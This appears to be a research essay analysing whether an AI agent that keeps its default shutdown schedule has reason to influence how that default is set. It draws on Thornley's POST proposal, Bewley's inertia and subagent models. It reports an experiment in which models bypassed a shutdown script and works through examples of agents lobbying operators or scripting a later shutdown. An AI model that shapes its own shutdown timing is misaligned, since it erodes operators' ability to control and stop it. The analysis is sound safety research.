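# Incentives for an inertial AI agent to shape its own shutdown default

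## Shutdown schedules, incomplete preferences and the rule of keeping the default

An inertial agent is an artificial agent that keeps its current shutdown schedule unless it strictly prefers another available one. Its shutdown schedule is the time at which it will stop running or, if that is uncertain, the probability of each possible time. The idea combines AI safety research on agents that let people turn them off with the economic theory of choice by people who cannot rank all of their options, two bodies of work that are seldom connected. Inertia is attractive for safety because an inertial agent mostly leaves its schedule alone once it has one. But an agent that is already running when people set its schedule may be able to influence their choice, whether they are engineers writing a configuration file, a company adopting a policy, or an operator accepting an existing setting. Writers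 in both fields have seldom asked, in this form, whether inertia itself gives the agent a reason to do so.

### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley defines the problem as creating agents that shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. These demands conflict because an agent can do little towards most goals after it has shut down. An agent that can browse the web, send messages and copy itself to other servers has the means to resist shutdown. Removing those abilities would make it much less useful, so Thornley looks for preferences that would leave it without a motive to resist. Nate Soares and colleagues had asked for more in 2015. Their conditions, as listed in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), are that the agent should tolerate or assist attempts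 to turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. An agent that nudges its operators towards a later schedule, before anyone has fixed one, disobeys no order to shut down. The conditions it might break are those on preventing shutdown and on manipulation.

Researchers disagree about how far current systems resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three capable models of 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got past the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind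 then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them that the way to shut themselves down was to continue to the next task. Thorstad concludes that one study of one task, with no serious harm at stake, is weak evidence about catastrophes. That seems fair, but the question about inertia is what an agent with a certain kind of preferences would do, which doesn't depend on how present models behave.

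### Trajectories and preferential gaps

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that makes up one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. Its length is the time until shutdown. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. Thornley defines preference in terms of behavior, so an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when both are available. A preference in this sense implies nothing about what, if anything, the agent feels.

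An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. The first is indifference, which ends when one option gets slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills will prefer whichever one gets a fourth. The second is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists after some small improvement or worsening of one option. For example, a person might have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown at particular salaries, and most likely still have none if the clown's salary rose by a dollar. Preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete. The person does not consider the two careers equally good, because if they did, they would prefer the clown career once it paid a dollar more.

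Thornley gives a short argument for why gaps matter for shutdown. Suppose a useful agent makes money for its owner, so it prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1. Suppose also that a shorter run is available and that the agent's preferences are complete, so wherever it has no preference, it is indifferent. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it prefers the $2 run to the short run. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it prefers the short run to the $1 run. So it must have a preference between the short run and at least one of the long runs. If we add long runs that earn $3, $4 and so on, the agent can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of the long runs. All the other comparisons give it some motive to delay shutdown or to bring it forward.

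Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent never ranks two trajectories that end at different times, however good the work in one of them, because improving the work without changing that trajectory's length still leaves the two lengths different.

This leaves open how an agent acts when it has no preference between two options. Thornley's agents choose at random. In a footnote, Thornley mentions another way to define the lack of a preference, on which the agent would not trade either option for the other and keeps whichever it already had. An inertial agent is of this second kind. This matters here because the option already in place can determine which one it chooses, while it has no effect on an agent that chooses at random.

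The improvement test needs a small adjustment for agents that keep the default. An agent that holds the early schedule and refuses the late one might prefer the early one, so an observer has to repeat the trial with the late schedule as the default. If the agent refuses to leave that one too, it has no preference between them. The observer then improves the alternative slightly. An indifferent agent will switch, while an agent with a preferential gap will keep the default if the improvement is small enough.

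### Bewley's inertia rule

The rule of keeping the default comes from the economist Truman Bewley. Bewley (1986) proposed a theory of choice under uncertainty that drops the assumption of complete preferences and adds an assumption of inertia, meaning that the decision maker accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. He wanted to formalize Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. Under uncertainty, the decision maker uses a set of probability distributions. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, Bewley (2011) states that the decision maker then leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

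Suppose someone offers a bondholder shares in exchange for the bonds. The bonds do better on gloomy forecasts and the shares do better on hopeful ones, and the bondholder has no grounds for settling on one forecast. The bondholder keeps the bonds, but would have kept the shares if they had started with those instead.

It is not obvious that this is a sensible way to behave. In the published version of the theory, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley took it as the central problem to make the inertia assumption precise and to defend its rationality, and offered three versions of it. A distinction in Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, helps to show why the assumption needs a defence of its own. An option is *maximal* if the agent strictly prefers nothing else on offer to it, and *optimal* if it is at least as good as everything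 else on offer. With complete preferences these come to the same thing. With incomplete preferences an agent may face several maximal options and no optimal one, and then its preferences do not determine what it does. Inertia fills the hole by selecting the default whenever the default is maximal. So the default does work that, in an ordinary agent, preferences would do. (The rule does not specify which alternative to take when the agent prefers several of them to the default.)

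Requiring unanimity is also a choice. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) compares Bewley's condition with one from Lehrer and Teper, under which one option counts as at least as good as another if at least one distribution in the set favours it. Bewley's condition keeps preferences transitive, so an agent that ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z, but it allows preferences to be incomplete, which leaves gaps for a default to fill. Lehrer and Teper's condition leaves no such gaps because it makes preferences complete, but it gives up transitivity.

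### Several utility functions in place of several forecasts

Bewley's theory is not about shutdown, and it needs one change before it fits. Bewley's decision maker has a single utility function, so a settled view of what outcomes are worth, and many probability distributions. An agent facing shutdown may have exact probabilities and still have no ranking of a short run against a long one. The natural move is to swap the parts. Give the agent one probability distribution and a set *U* of utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every trajectory. The agent strictly prefers lottery X to lottery Y when

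E[*u*(X)] > E[*u*(Y)] for every *u* in *U*,

where E stands for the expected value. The inertia rule then reads: keep the default D unless some available X satisfies E[*u*(X)] > E[*u*(D)] for every *u* in *U*. One dissenting function is enough to hold the agent where it is.

Two functions are enough to see this at work. Suppose somebody scores the agent's work from 0 to 10. Let function A be the score, plus 11 if the run is long. Let function B be the score, plus 11 if the run is short. For a short run with work scoring 3 and a long run with work scoring 9, the values are:

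| | Short run, score 3 | Long run, score 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | 3 | 20 |
| Function B | 14 | 9 |

Function A ranks the long run higher and function B ranks the short one higher, so the agent has no preference. If the long run's score rises to 10, B still ranks it below the short run, 10 to 14. The lack of preference remains after the improvement, so it is a preferential gap, and no score on the scale can remove it. (If scores had no ceiling, the set would need functions with ever larger bonuses.) When two runs have the same length, the bonus cancels out and both functions rank them by score. The agent therefore ranks runs of equal length by the quality of the work and never ranks runs of different lengths, which is the pattern Thornley wants.

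The agent would still abandon a poor default. If the default were a short run with careless work scoring 1, and a short run with careful work scoring 3 were available, both functions would favour the change and the agent would switch. Inertia protects the default's timing. The formula doesn't specify why the agent keeps a default. The reason could be that it doubts its own goals, that switching carries a penalty, or that its designers imposed the rule.

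### Two stages and a worked example

The default is the schedule that takes effect if nobody chooses another. At the *setting stage*, nobody has fixed the default yet, and the agent can influence which schedule it will be. At the later *choice stage*, a default is in place, and the agent may keep it or switch. The inertia rule as stated so far covers the choice stage.

Suppose an agent has to summarise a legal case, and the summary will be scored from 0 to 10. The summary will score 3 if the agent is shut down after 60,000 steps and 9 if it is shut down after 110,000. At the setting stage, the early schedule has a 65% chance of becoming the default and the late schedule has a 35% chance. The agent can cut the early schedule's chance to 25%, perhaps by writing a runtime-management script or lobbying its operators. Doing so takes effort away from the summary, lowering its score by 2 points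 whichever schedule becomes the default. The numbers are adapted from a test prompt in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. In that prompt, the percentages are chances of shutdown itself, and there is no separate setting stage.

| | Chance of early default | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the default alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.10 |
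| Influence the default | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |

The expected scores assume that the default won't change once it is set. Leaving the default alone gives 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10, while spending effort to influence it gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50. An agent that maximises expected score therefore influences the default, even though its work is worse at either length. Doing so moves 40 percentage points of probability from a schedule worth 3 to a schedule worth 9, which adds 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 points. The agent would accept any loss smaller than that, and here the effort lowers its score by 2 points on either schedule.

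### Leverage and motive

The example involves both leverage and motive, which are separate. *Leverage* is how much changing the default changes the outcome, and *motive* is whether the agent prefers the changed outcome. An agent needs both to have a reason to put any effort into influencing the default.

The score-maximiser would rather score 9 than 3, but whether it gains from influencing the default depends on what it can do later. If it can switch schedules freely at the choice stage, it will move to the late schedule whatever the default is and score 9 for certain, so it has no reason to influence the default at the setting stage. If it loses points by switching later, the default matters, but only a little when the loss is small. With the figures above, effort at the setting stage is worthwhile only if a later switch would lose it more than 5 points, because the effort takes 2 points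 and avoids that loss in 40% of cases, and 40% of 5 is 2.

The inertial agent with functions A and B has no preference between an early shutdown with work scoring 3 and a late one with work scoring 9, so at the choice stage it keeps whichever schedule it finds, even if switching is free. The default therefore determines when the agent shuts down. But the same lack of preference makes it hard to see what the agent would gain by getting one default instead of the other. The score-maximiser could compare expected scores of 5.50 and 5.10, whereas the inertial agent has no single expected score to raise because it has two utility functions and no rule for averaging them.

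The agent's leverage is hard to dispute, because it follows from the inertia rule and the gap in the agent's preferences. The dispute is mainly about motive. The agent ranks neither schedule above the other when it holds one of them, but it is disputed whether it can still prefer, when the default is being set, that a particular one become the default.

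## The case that keeping the default creates a reason to choose it

Inertia makes early influence last. In the legal-summary example, effort at the setting stage makes the late schedule 40 percentage points more likely to be the default. The effect on the actual time of shutdown depends on what the agent does at the choice stage. Let *p* be the chance that the agent ends up on the late schedule if that schedule is the default, and *q* the chance if the early schedule is the default. The effort then raises the chance that the agent ends up on the late schedule by 40 × (*p* − *q*) percentage points.

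| Behaviour at the choice stage | *p* | *q* | Shift in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps either schedule | 1 | 0 | 40 points |
| Keeps the default nine times in ten, otherwise switches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 32 points |
| Tosses a fair coin between the schedules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 points |
| Always takes the late schedule | 1 | 1 | 0 points |

Thornley's agents choose at random when they lack a preference, so they behave like the coin-tosser. As long as both schedules are still available at the choice stage, such an agent shuts down late half the time, regardless of what happened to the default at the setting stage. The inertial agent can have the same gap in its preferences, but it keeps the default, so any change to the default carries over in full to when it shuts down.

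People who want to commit themselves to a later decision usually need a device, such as a contract or a deposit they lose if they change course. An inertial agent doesn't need one, because it will later keep whichever schedule was set. If anything in the agent favours one of the two schedules when the default is being set, a small effort at that point can secure that schedule permanently.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

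An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on how the agent got there as well as on the agent's current options. *Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) models agents like this. In its example, an agent choosing pizza prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. If offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps the one it has. Like Thornley, Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference.

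Wentworth compares the agent to a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous agreement, as an alternative to supposing that the agent secretly likes one topping more. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. Both approve a move from cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but one of them always vetoes swapping one topping for the other. Neither member is undecided about anything, so only the committee has a preference gap.

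The model is quite general. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided that they never run in a circle. The smallest number of members that will do is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizza. The shutdown agent also has two members, because functions A and B play exactly this part, and a dissenting function is a veto. (Wentworth's members approve a change that leaves them no worse off, while the inertia rule requires a strict gain for everyone. The difference doesn't matter here.)

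Wentworth traces path dependence to hidden state, meaning internal variables that a system's past has changed and that an outsider may not see. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. New York looks the same to an observer in both cases, but the model must include two separate states for it, with no way to move from one to the other. Wentworth's main case is financial markets, where two markets with the same prices can hold different portfolios because past trades have left wealth in different hands.

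For an inertial agent, the default is such a variable. Two otherwise identical copies of the agent, offered the same schedules, could stop at different times because somebody set their defaults differently.

The pizza model does not specify which topping the agent takes when it has no pizza yet, and Wentworth leaves uncertainty as an open problem. Both difficulties arise at the setting stage, where the agent holds neither schedule and its efforts change only their probabilities. Applying the committee to this stage therefore extends Wentworth's argument and requires an assumption about who acts there.

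### One member acts first

Suppose member A alone controls what the agent does at the setting stage, perhaps because the component that writes the runtime script was trained on long jobs. Both members still have vetoes at the choice stage. A still gets an 11-point bonus for a long run, and B still gets one for a short run. The effort again takes 2 points of work and cuts the chance of an early default from 65% to 25%.

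| | Expected value for A | Expected value for B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the default alone | 8.95 | 12.25 |
| Influence the default | 13.75 | 8.25 |

Leaving the default alone gives A 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 20 = 8.95. Influencing it gives A 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 18 = 13.75, so A influences it. If the late schedule then becomes the default, switching to the early one would raise B from 7 to 12 but lower A from 18 to 1, so A vetoes the switch and the agent follows the late schedule. A has given up 2 points of work only to move probability between shutdown times, which the condition called Neutrality forbids.

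The lock depends on both vetoes. Without B's veto, A could move the agent from the early schedule to the late one at the choice stage and would not need to spend anything beforehand. Without A's veto, B would reverse whatever A had arranged.

If B controlled the setting stage instead, it would have a weaker incentive to push the other way. With scores of 3 and 9, B gains only 5 when the early schedule replaces the late one, while A gains 17 from the opposite change. The early schedule already has a 65% chance, so B can add at most 35 percentage points, worth 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 to it. This is less than the effort cost of 2, so B would not act, though it would if the cost were 1. The stakes differ because the longer run improves the summary by six points, which raises A's stake and lowers B's. When more time improves the work, a member that favours late shutdown therefore has more to gain from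 acting first, even though the committee as a whole ranks neither schedule above the other.

### Voters who bargain over tomorrow's default

Nobody seems to have published a direct statement that an artificial agent that keeps the status quo would try to set that status quo. Economists have worked out a similar mechanism for voters in some detail, in what they call bargaining with an *endogenous status quo*. Each agreement stays in force until the parties reach another, so each decision sets the default for the next one.

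Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, found that players in this position disagree more often than they would if the status quo were set from outside. In the 2011 version of the paper, two players choose between two policies, left and right, in each of infinitely many periods. Their preferences change from period to period, and the policy changes only if both agree. Each player has a number for how much better right suits them today than left, which is negative when left suits them better. A player who cared only about today would vote right whenever this number was above zero.

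The players don't always vote for the option they currently prefer, because today's vote also affects their bargaining position tomorrow. Dziuda and Loeper solve a case in which the two players' numbers average 1 and 0.01, the same random shock hits both, and a payoff one period later is worth 95% of the same payoff now. The first player votes right unless their number drops below −1.25, and the second votes left unless theirs rises above 0.8. Their preferences conflict in 34% of periods, but their votes conflict in 77%.

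Both of these players lean right on average, but the second one defends left because the status quo matters only in periods when the two disagree. In those periods, the second player is the one who favours left. More disagreement also makes a status quo last longer, which makes it worth more to defend and so produces more disagreement. If the players are patient enough and far enough apart, they stop responding to events altogether.

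The bias disappears if an outsider sets the status quo in every period, because today's vote then has no effect on tomorrow's default. It also disappears when a single player can always change the policy alone. These results match the leverage calculation, in which early influence is worthless to an agent that can freely correct the schedule later.

*Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) presents a model that gives one side more control over the next default. In the 2012 version, two parties divide a budget each period between a public good and payments to themselves. One party, chosen at random, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the status quo applies if the other party refuses. When spending on the public good is discretionary, it falls to zero without an agreement, and the proposer picks the level it likes best for that period. When spending is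 mandatory, the last level carries over without an agreement. The party that cares more about the public good then sets spending above its own ideal for the period, to protect itself in case it loses the power to propose. This motive is stronger when power changes hands more often.

If the parties value the public good very differently, this party even spends more than is efficient, because when the other party gains power, it will have to pay this party to accept a cut in the default.

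The parties in these models resemble the members of the committee. Each has a complete ranking, and each can veto later changes. The default matters more often in the shutdown committee than in the case Dziuda and Loeper solved, where the players sometimes agree about the policy and the status quo is then irrelevant. Members A and B disagree about every pair of schedules of different lengths, so the default always decides the length.

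### When the veto applies at the setting stage too

Member A got its way because it acted alone. Suppose that B has a veto at the setting stage as well, and that the schedules keep their chances of 65% and 35% unless both members approve a change. B refuses a push towards a late default, which would lower its expected value from 12.25 to 8.25, and A refuses a push towards an early one. The leverage is unchanged, but neither member can use it alone, so the agent leaves the default as it is and spends its effort on the summary.

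A general result supports this reply. Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016), in *Collective Commitment*, ask when a group gains from being able to commit to a plan. The answer depends on a condition they call *power consistency*. If two plans differ in a single future decision, the people who could choose between the plans today must be the same people who would make that decision later. When the condition holds, the ability to commit doesn't help, because either the group has no better plan than the one it would follow anyway, or the better plans form a cycle in which each loses to another.

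In the opening example, three equal groups of voters face a moderate reform that may open the way to a radical one. One majority prefers a promise to stop at the moderate reform over no reform, another prefers a promise to go further over a promise to stop, and a third prefers no reform over going further. Each option therefore loses to another. But when power consistency fails, in some cases one plan beats all the others, and committing to it early is worthwhile. A committee with the same vetoes at both stages satisfies power consistency, while one in which A acts alone at the setting stage does not.

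The reply is strong, but it needs more than equal vetoes, because the value of a veto depends on what happens when a member uses it. The reply works only if refusal doesn't change the chances of the two schedules. Suppose instead that the agent never starts the task without an agreed schedule, and that both members value this at 0. B would then accept a late default, which it values at 9, and A would accept an early one, which it values at 3, so whichever member makes the final offer gets its own schedule. The proposer prevails in the same way under discretionary spending in Bowen and colleagues' model.

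Repeated tasks create another difficulty, because a member can also use a veto to protect a default. Suppose each task's schedule becomes the default for the next, starting with the early schedule, and the bonuses are 4 instead of 11. The first task scores 3 if short and 9 if long, so both members would gain from a long run: A would go from 3 to 13, and B from 7 to 9. The second task scores 5 at either length. B would then get 9 from a short run and 5 from a long one, but A's veto would prevent a return to the short run. B therefore refuses the change on the first task, giving up 2 points now to avoid losing 4 later. Dziuda and Loeper's voters behave the same way, and the behaviour arises with vetoes at every stage. However, it requires members who sometimes agree about length. With bonuses of 11 they never agree, so B has no change to block on strategic grounds.

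Much also depends on whether the members exist. If functions A and B are only an analyst's way of writing down the agent's preferences, nothing inside the agent corresponds to a member that could act first. But some designs do contain separate members. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and David Lorell describe an AI built from two subagents, one pursuing the task and the other pursuing shutdown. Each can veto any action, and the AI takes a default action if they disagree. At the first step, any action they approve must therefore be at least as good for both of them as the default action, so the design builds in the reply's assumption.

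The proposal also lists ways this could fail. Wentworth and Lorell call the choice of default action the first and most important problem it adds. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but a shutdown subagent that is content with doing nothing would veto everything else. They also leave open how to stop a subagent from bypassing the negotiation and acting on the world by itself. One reader commented that each subagent would have an incentive to destroy the other before anyone could press the shutdown button, to get rid of its veto. This is close to the argument for "yes", except that the agent would have a reason to attack the veto early instead of the default.

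### Where a definite ranking could come from

The argument therefore needs an early actor with a definite ranking of the schedules. Given such an actor, the rest follows from a theorem of Thornley's that Thorstad restates. The agent in the theorem can leave a shutdown button alone, lower the chance that somebody presses it, or raise that chance. If it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably lower the chance. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent reasons backwards from its predicted later choices and does not intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the button.

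The setting stage has the same structure if an early default takes the place of a press. An inertial agent reasoning backwards predicts that it will keep whichever schedule becomes the default, so each default leads to a different shutdown time. If it prefers one of those times, it interferes with the setting of the default, provided that the benefit of the shift outweighs the downside of interfering. If it prefers neither, this part of the theorem gives no reason to expect interference.

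A ranking could come from how the members settle their differences, and not only from one member seizing control. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* examines an agent that multiplies the utility of a task subagent by that of a shutdown subagent and maximises the expected product, a compromise based on the work of John Nash. The agent shuts down on command if its designers choose suitable utilities. But unless the product is equal with and without a press of the shutdown button, the agent can gain from an earlier action that changes the chance of a press, even when that action does some damage to the task.

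In the legal-summary example, the product of the members' values is 3 × 14 = 42 for the early schedule and 20 × 9 = 180 for the late one. If the agent leaves the default alone, the expected product is 0.65 × 42 + 0.35 × 180 = 90.3. If it influences the default, the products fall to 12 and 126 because the work is worse, but the expected product rises to 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 126 = 97.5. An agent following this compromise would accept worse work to influence the default, although B would have refused if it were voting alone.

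An agent that used the same compromise at the choice stage would switch to the late schedule, and if switching were free, it would have no reason to spend effort on the default earlier. The default is worth influencing only if the members compromise at the setting stage and go back to using their vetoes at the choice stage. This combination is odd, but *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) considers a similar one, in which members look far ahead when they make agreements and not at all when they later trade.

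## The case that an inertial agent gains nothing by changing the default

The argument for early influence depends on the agent preferring one shutdown time to another before the default is fixed. An agent without such a preference could influence the default but would have no reason to. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that we can build such agents by training them to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. Because the agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. This makes it neutral about when it shuts down, so it doesn't resist shutdown when resisting would mean giving something up.

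Thornley applies this argument to agents that might block a shutdown, and doesn't discuss agents that might influence a default. The agents in the argument also choose at random when they lack a preference, so they are not inertial. The steps apply almost unchanged to the stage where the default is set, but inertia matters in some of the cases they leave open.

### No preference between different lengths

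POST applies to single runs, but at the setting stage the agent chooses between lotteries. In the legal-summary example, leaving the default alone gives one lottery and influencing it gives another.

Thornley calls two lotteries *same-length* if they give nonzero probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. The two lotteries in the example are same-length because both shutdown times are possible under each. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between same-length lotteries, and derives this condition from POST and three further assumptions.

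When two lotteries have no length in common, only one assumption is needed to show that the agent should prefer neither: an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. POST rules out every such preference between results of different lengths.

It is harder to show that the agent lacks a preference between lotteries whose run lengths only partly overlap. Suppose one lottery gives a short run earning $3 for certain, and another gives a short run earning $2 in two of three equally likely cases and a long run earning $5 in the third. Preferring the first seems natural, because it is better in two cases and unranked in the third. But Thornley constructs a chain of six lotteries in which each beats the next on the same grounds and the last beats the first. An agent whose preferences never run in a circle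 can't have all six preferences, and having only some would be arbitrary, so it has none.

Thornley expects capable agents to face only same-length lotteries once people deploy them. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never raise that probability, whatever it observed, and would accept any bet against that length, whatever the odds. So an agent that lobbies for a late default should still give the early one some chance. If a POST agent instead saw influencing the default and leaving it alone as simply a choice between late and early shutdown, it would choose between them at random.

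### No paying for shifts between unranked options

The next step is the principle that an agent that lacks a preference between several options prefers not to give anything up to make some of them more likely. In Thornley's illustration, an ice cream shop gives away a cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. The server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, and a customer who has no preference between any of the flavours declines. The customer would also decline if the dollar were due only when one particular flavour came up.

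Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of capable agents. Suppose that on Mondays the customer may pick a flavour or spin the wheel, and is willing to spin. On Tuesdays the customer must spin, but pays a dollar to bias the wheel. These choices are inconsistent, because someone who preferred one flavour would pick it on Monday, and someone with no preference would keep the dollar on Tuesday.

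The other reason comes from training. A coffee-fetching agent may take either of two identical cups, because its user doesn't care which. If a barista hands over a cup at random, bribing the barista to favour the right-hand one wastes the user's money, so training will discourage the bribe.

This second reason is weaker for shutdown times than for coffee. Users often care how long an agent runs, since a longer run may produce a better summary. Developers would train the agent to have no preference about how long it runs for safety reasons, and what it learned from the coffee cups would have to carry over to a case where the user isn't indifferent. But developers don't have to rely on that. Thornley also suggests training the agent directly on offers such as a chance to spend ten seconds making early shutdown less likely, with a lower reward for accepting.

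### Neutrality in the legal-summary example

Together these steps imply Neutrality. In its exact form, the agent reliably chooses lottery X over lottery Y if three things hold:

1. X and Y are same-length lotteries.
2. For at least one possible length, the agent prefers what X gives at that length to what Y gives.
3. At every other possible length, X is at least as good as Y.

To derive this, Thornley splits each lottery into parts, one for each length. The agent has no preference between the parts of X because their lengths differ. Moving from X to Y shifts probability between these unranked parts, makes at least one worse and makes none better, so the agent refuses to move.

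At the setting stage, the comparison looks like this:

| | Leave the default alone | Influence the default |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the early schedule becomes the default | 3 | 1 |
| Score if the late schedule becomes the default | 9 | 7 |
| Chance of the late schedule | 35% | 75% |
| Expected score | 5.10 | 5.50 |

The score-maximiser decides by the last row and influences the default. A neutral agent decides by the first two rows. Influencing the default scores worse whether shutdown is early or late, so the neutral agent leaves it alone. It would do the same even if it would lose only a hundredth of a point at one length, rather than two points, for the same 40-percentage-point shift in probability.

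Thornley's own example has the same structure. An agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. Allowing it yields 1 paperclip if the agent stops early and 3 if it stops late, while resisting yields 0 or 2. Resisting raises the chance of stopping late from 10% to 90%, which raises the expected number of paperclips from 1.2 to 1.8. A neutral agent still allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip whether it stops early or late.

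Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail for nonpayment or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores how its choice affects how long it runs, and Thorstad objects that it performs worse as a result.

Thornley anticipates this objection with a similar case, in which a shady character wants $10 to protect your parked car. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than have your windscreen smashed. A POST agent has no such preference for a late run scoring 7 over an early run scoring 3, so it isn't overlooking a benefit when it ignores the shift. This seems right about what the agent has reason to do. Thorstad's complaint is about whether the agent's owners would want such an agent, and it gives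 the agent no motive to influence its default.

### When influence costs something

Neutrality compares two options at a time, so to reach a conclusion about resistance in general, Thornley adds the condition that resisting shutdown is costly. This means that for each way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that gives the same possible lengths, is at least as good at every length, and is better at one or more. Thornley also assumes *Maximality*, on which the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. Under these assumptions, for each way of resisting, a neutral agent prefers some way of allowing shutdown, so it never resists.

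The proof uses only the first half of Maximality, which says that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another. The result therefore also holds for an inertial agent that meets this condition but keeps a default instead of choosing at random.

Thornley thinks the cost condition holds almost always, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. At the setting stage, the matching condition is that every way of influencing the default uses some of these resources. Writing a runtime-management script does use them, but influencing a default can take far less effort than resisting a shutdown. An agent that has to write a status report anyway may only need to choose one sentence over another, so the cost condition is less certain to hold at this stage.

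People can strengthen this case by giving the agent small reasons not to change its default. Thornley points out that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown would give an agent a reason not to resist, and a faint aversion to lobbying about its own schedule should work the same way. People could also pledge to stop cooperating with agents they catch resisting. These measures don't have to outweigh the benefits of a longer run, because an agent that is neutral about how long it runs will firmly refuse to resist or lobby if doing so has even a small disadvantage.

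### Free influence and the part inertia plays

Suppose the agent can end its status report by recommending the late schedule, recommending the early one, or making no recommendation. All three endings take the same effort, and the summary will score 3 or 9 whichever ending the agent picks. Recommending the late schedule raises that schedule's chance from 35% to 75%. No ending makes the work worse at either length, so Neutrality does not apply. Thornley's agents choose at random here, so they sometimes lobby for a later default without pursuing one. Maximality doesn't require them to pick each ending with equal probability, so their lobbying may not balance out.

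Inertia can prevent this, because there may be a default *action* even though there is no default schedule yet. If leaving out a recommendation counts as the default, an inertial agent leaves it out, because it doesn't strictly prefer either of the other endings. When influence is free, an inertial agent can therefore be safer than one that chooses at random.

This argument works only if leaving things alone is the default. Thornley mentions, as a drawback of inertia, that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. An agent writing its first report, for instance, has no earlier ending to keep. An agent that inherits a template recommending the late schedule does have a status quo, but inertia would lead it to leave that recommendation in.

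The agent with functions A and B ranks runs as POST requires, but it isn't neutral about lotteries. Even when influencing the default has a drawback, the agent has no preference between influencing it and leaving it alone, because function A favours influence and function B opposes it. A neutral agent would strictly prefer to leave the default alone.

Changing the size of the bonuses wouldn't help. To have a preferential gap between an early run and a late one, the agent needs a utility function that ranks the late run strictly higher, and that function will always favour giving up a little work for a better chance of the late run. Thornley notes that neutral agents violate Independence, the principle that mixing the same third lottery into two options should not reverse a preference between them. An agent that requires unanimity among expected utilities always satisfies Independence, so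 no set of utility functions can make it neutral.

The two kinds of agent behave differently if a routine for influencing the default is already running when the agent takes over, and stopping it would recover the lost work.

| Agent | Costly influence, not started | Costly influence, already running | Free influence, not started | Free influence, already running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, chooses at random | Leaves alone | Stops | Sometimes starts | Sometimes stops |
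| Neutral, inertial | Leaves alone | Stops | Leaves alone | Continues |
| Functions A and B, inertial | Leaves alone | Continues | Leaves alone | Continues |

The strongest case that the agent gains nothing therefore rests on Neutrality. An agent with only inertia and a preferential gap will leave the default alone if it was already doing so. A neutral agent will also stop influencing the default if that influence harms its work.

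### Influence as a by-product of good work

An agent can change its default without trying to. In Thornley's example, a neutral agent that wants paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. All of its resources go into making paperclips, so it has no better alternative at any length, and so resisting shutdown is not costly in the required sense.

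At the setting stage, the agent might save its notes on the legal case at regular intervals because this improves the summary. The operators then see that the work would survive a long run and adopt the late schedule. Neutrality doesn't discourage saving the notes, and even requires it if it improves the summary at both run lengths.

An agent's actions can also make early shutdown more likely as a by-product. In another of Thornley's examples, a neutral agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing makes early shutdown almost certain, but the agent steals anyway because it gets a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Similarly, a neutral agent would use a slightly better method of summarising even if the method annoyed its operators and led them to choose the early schedule.

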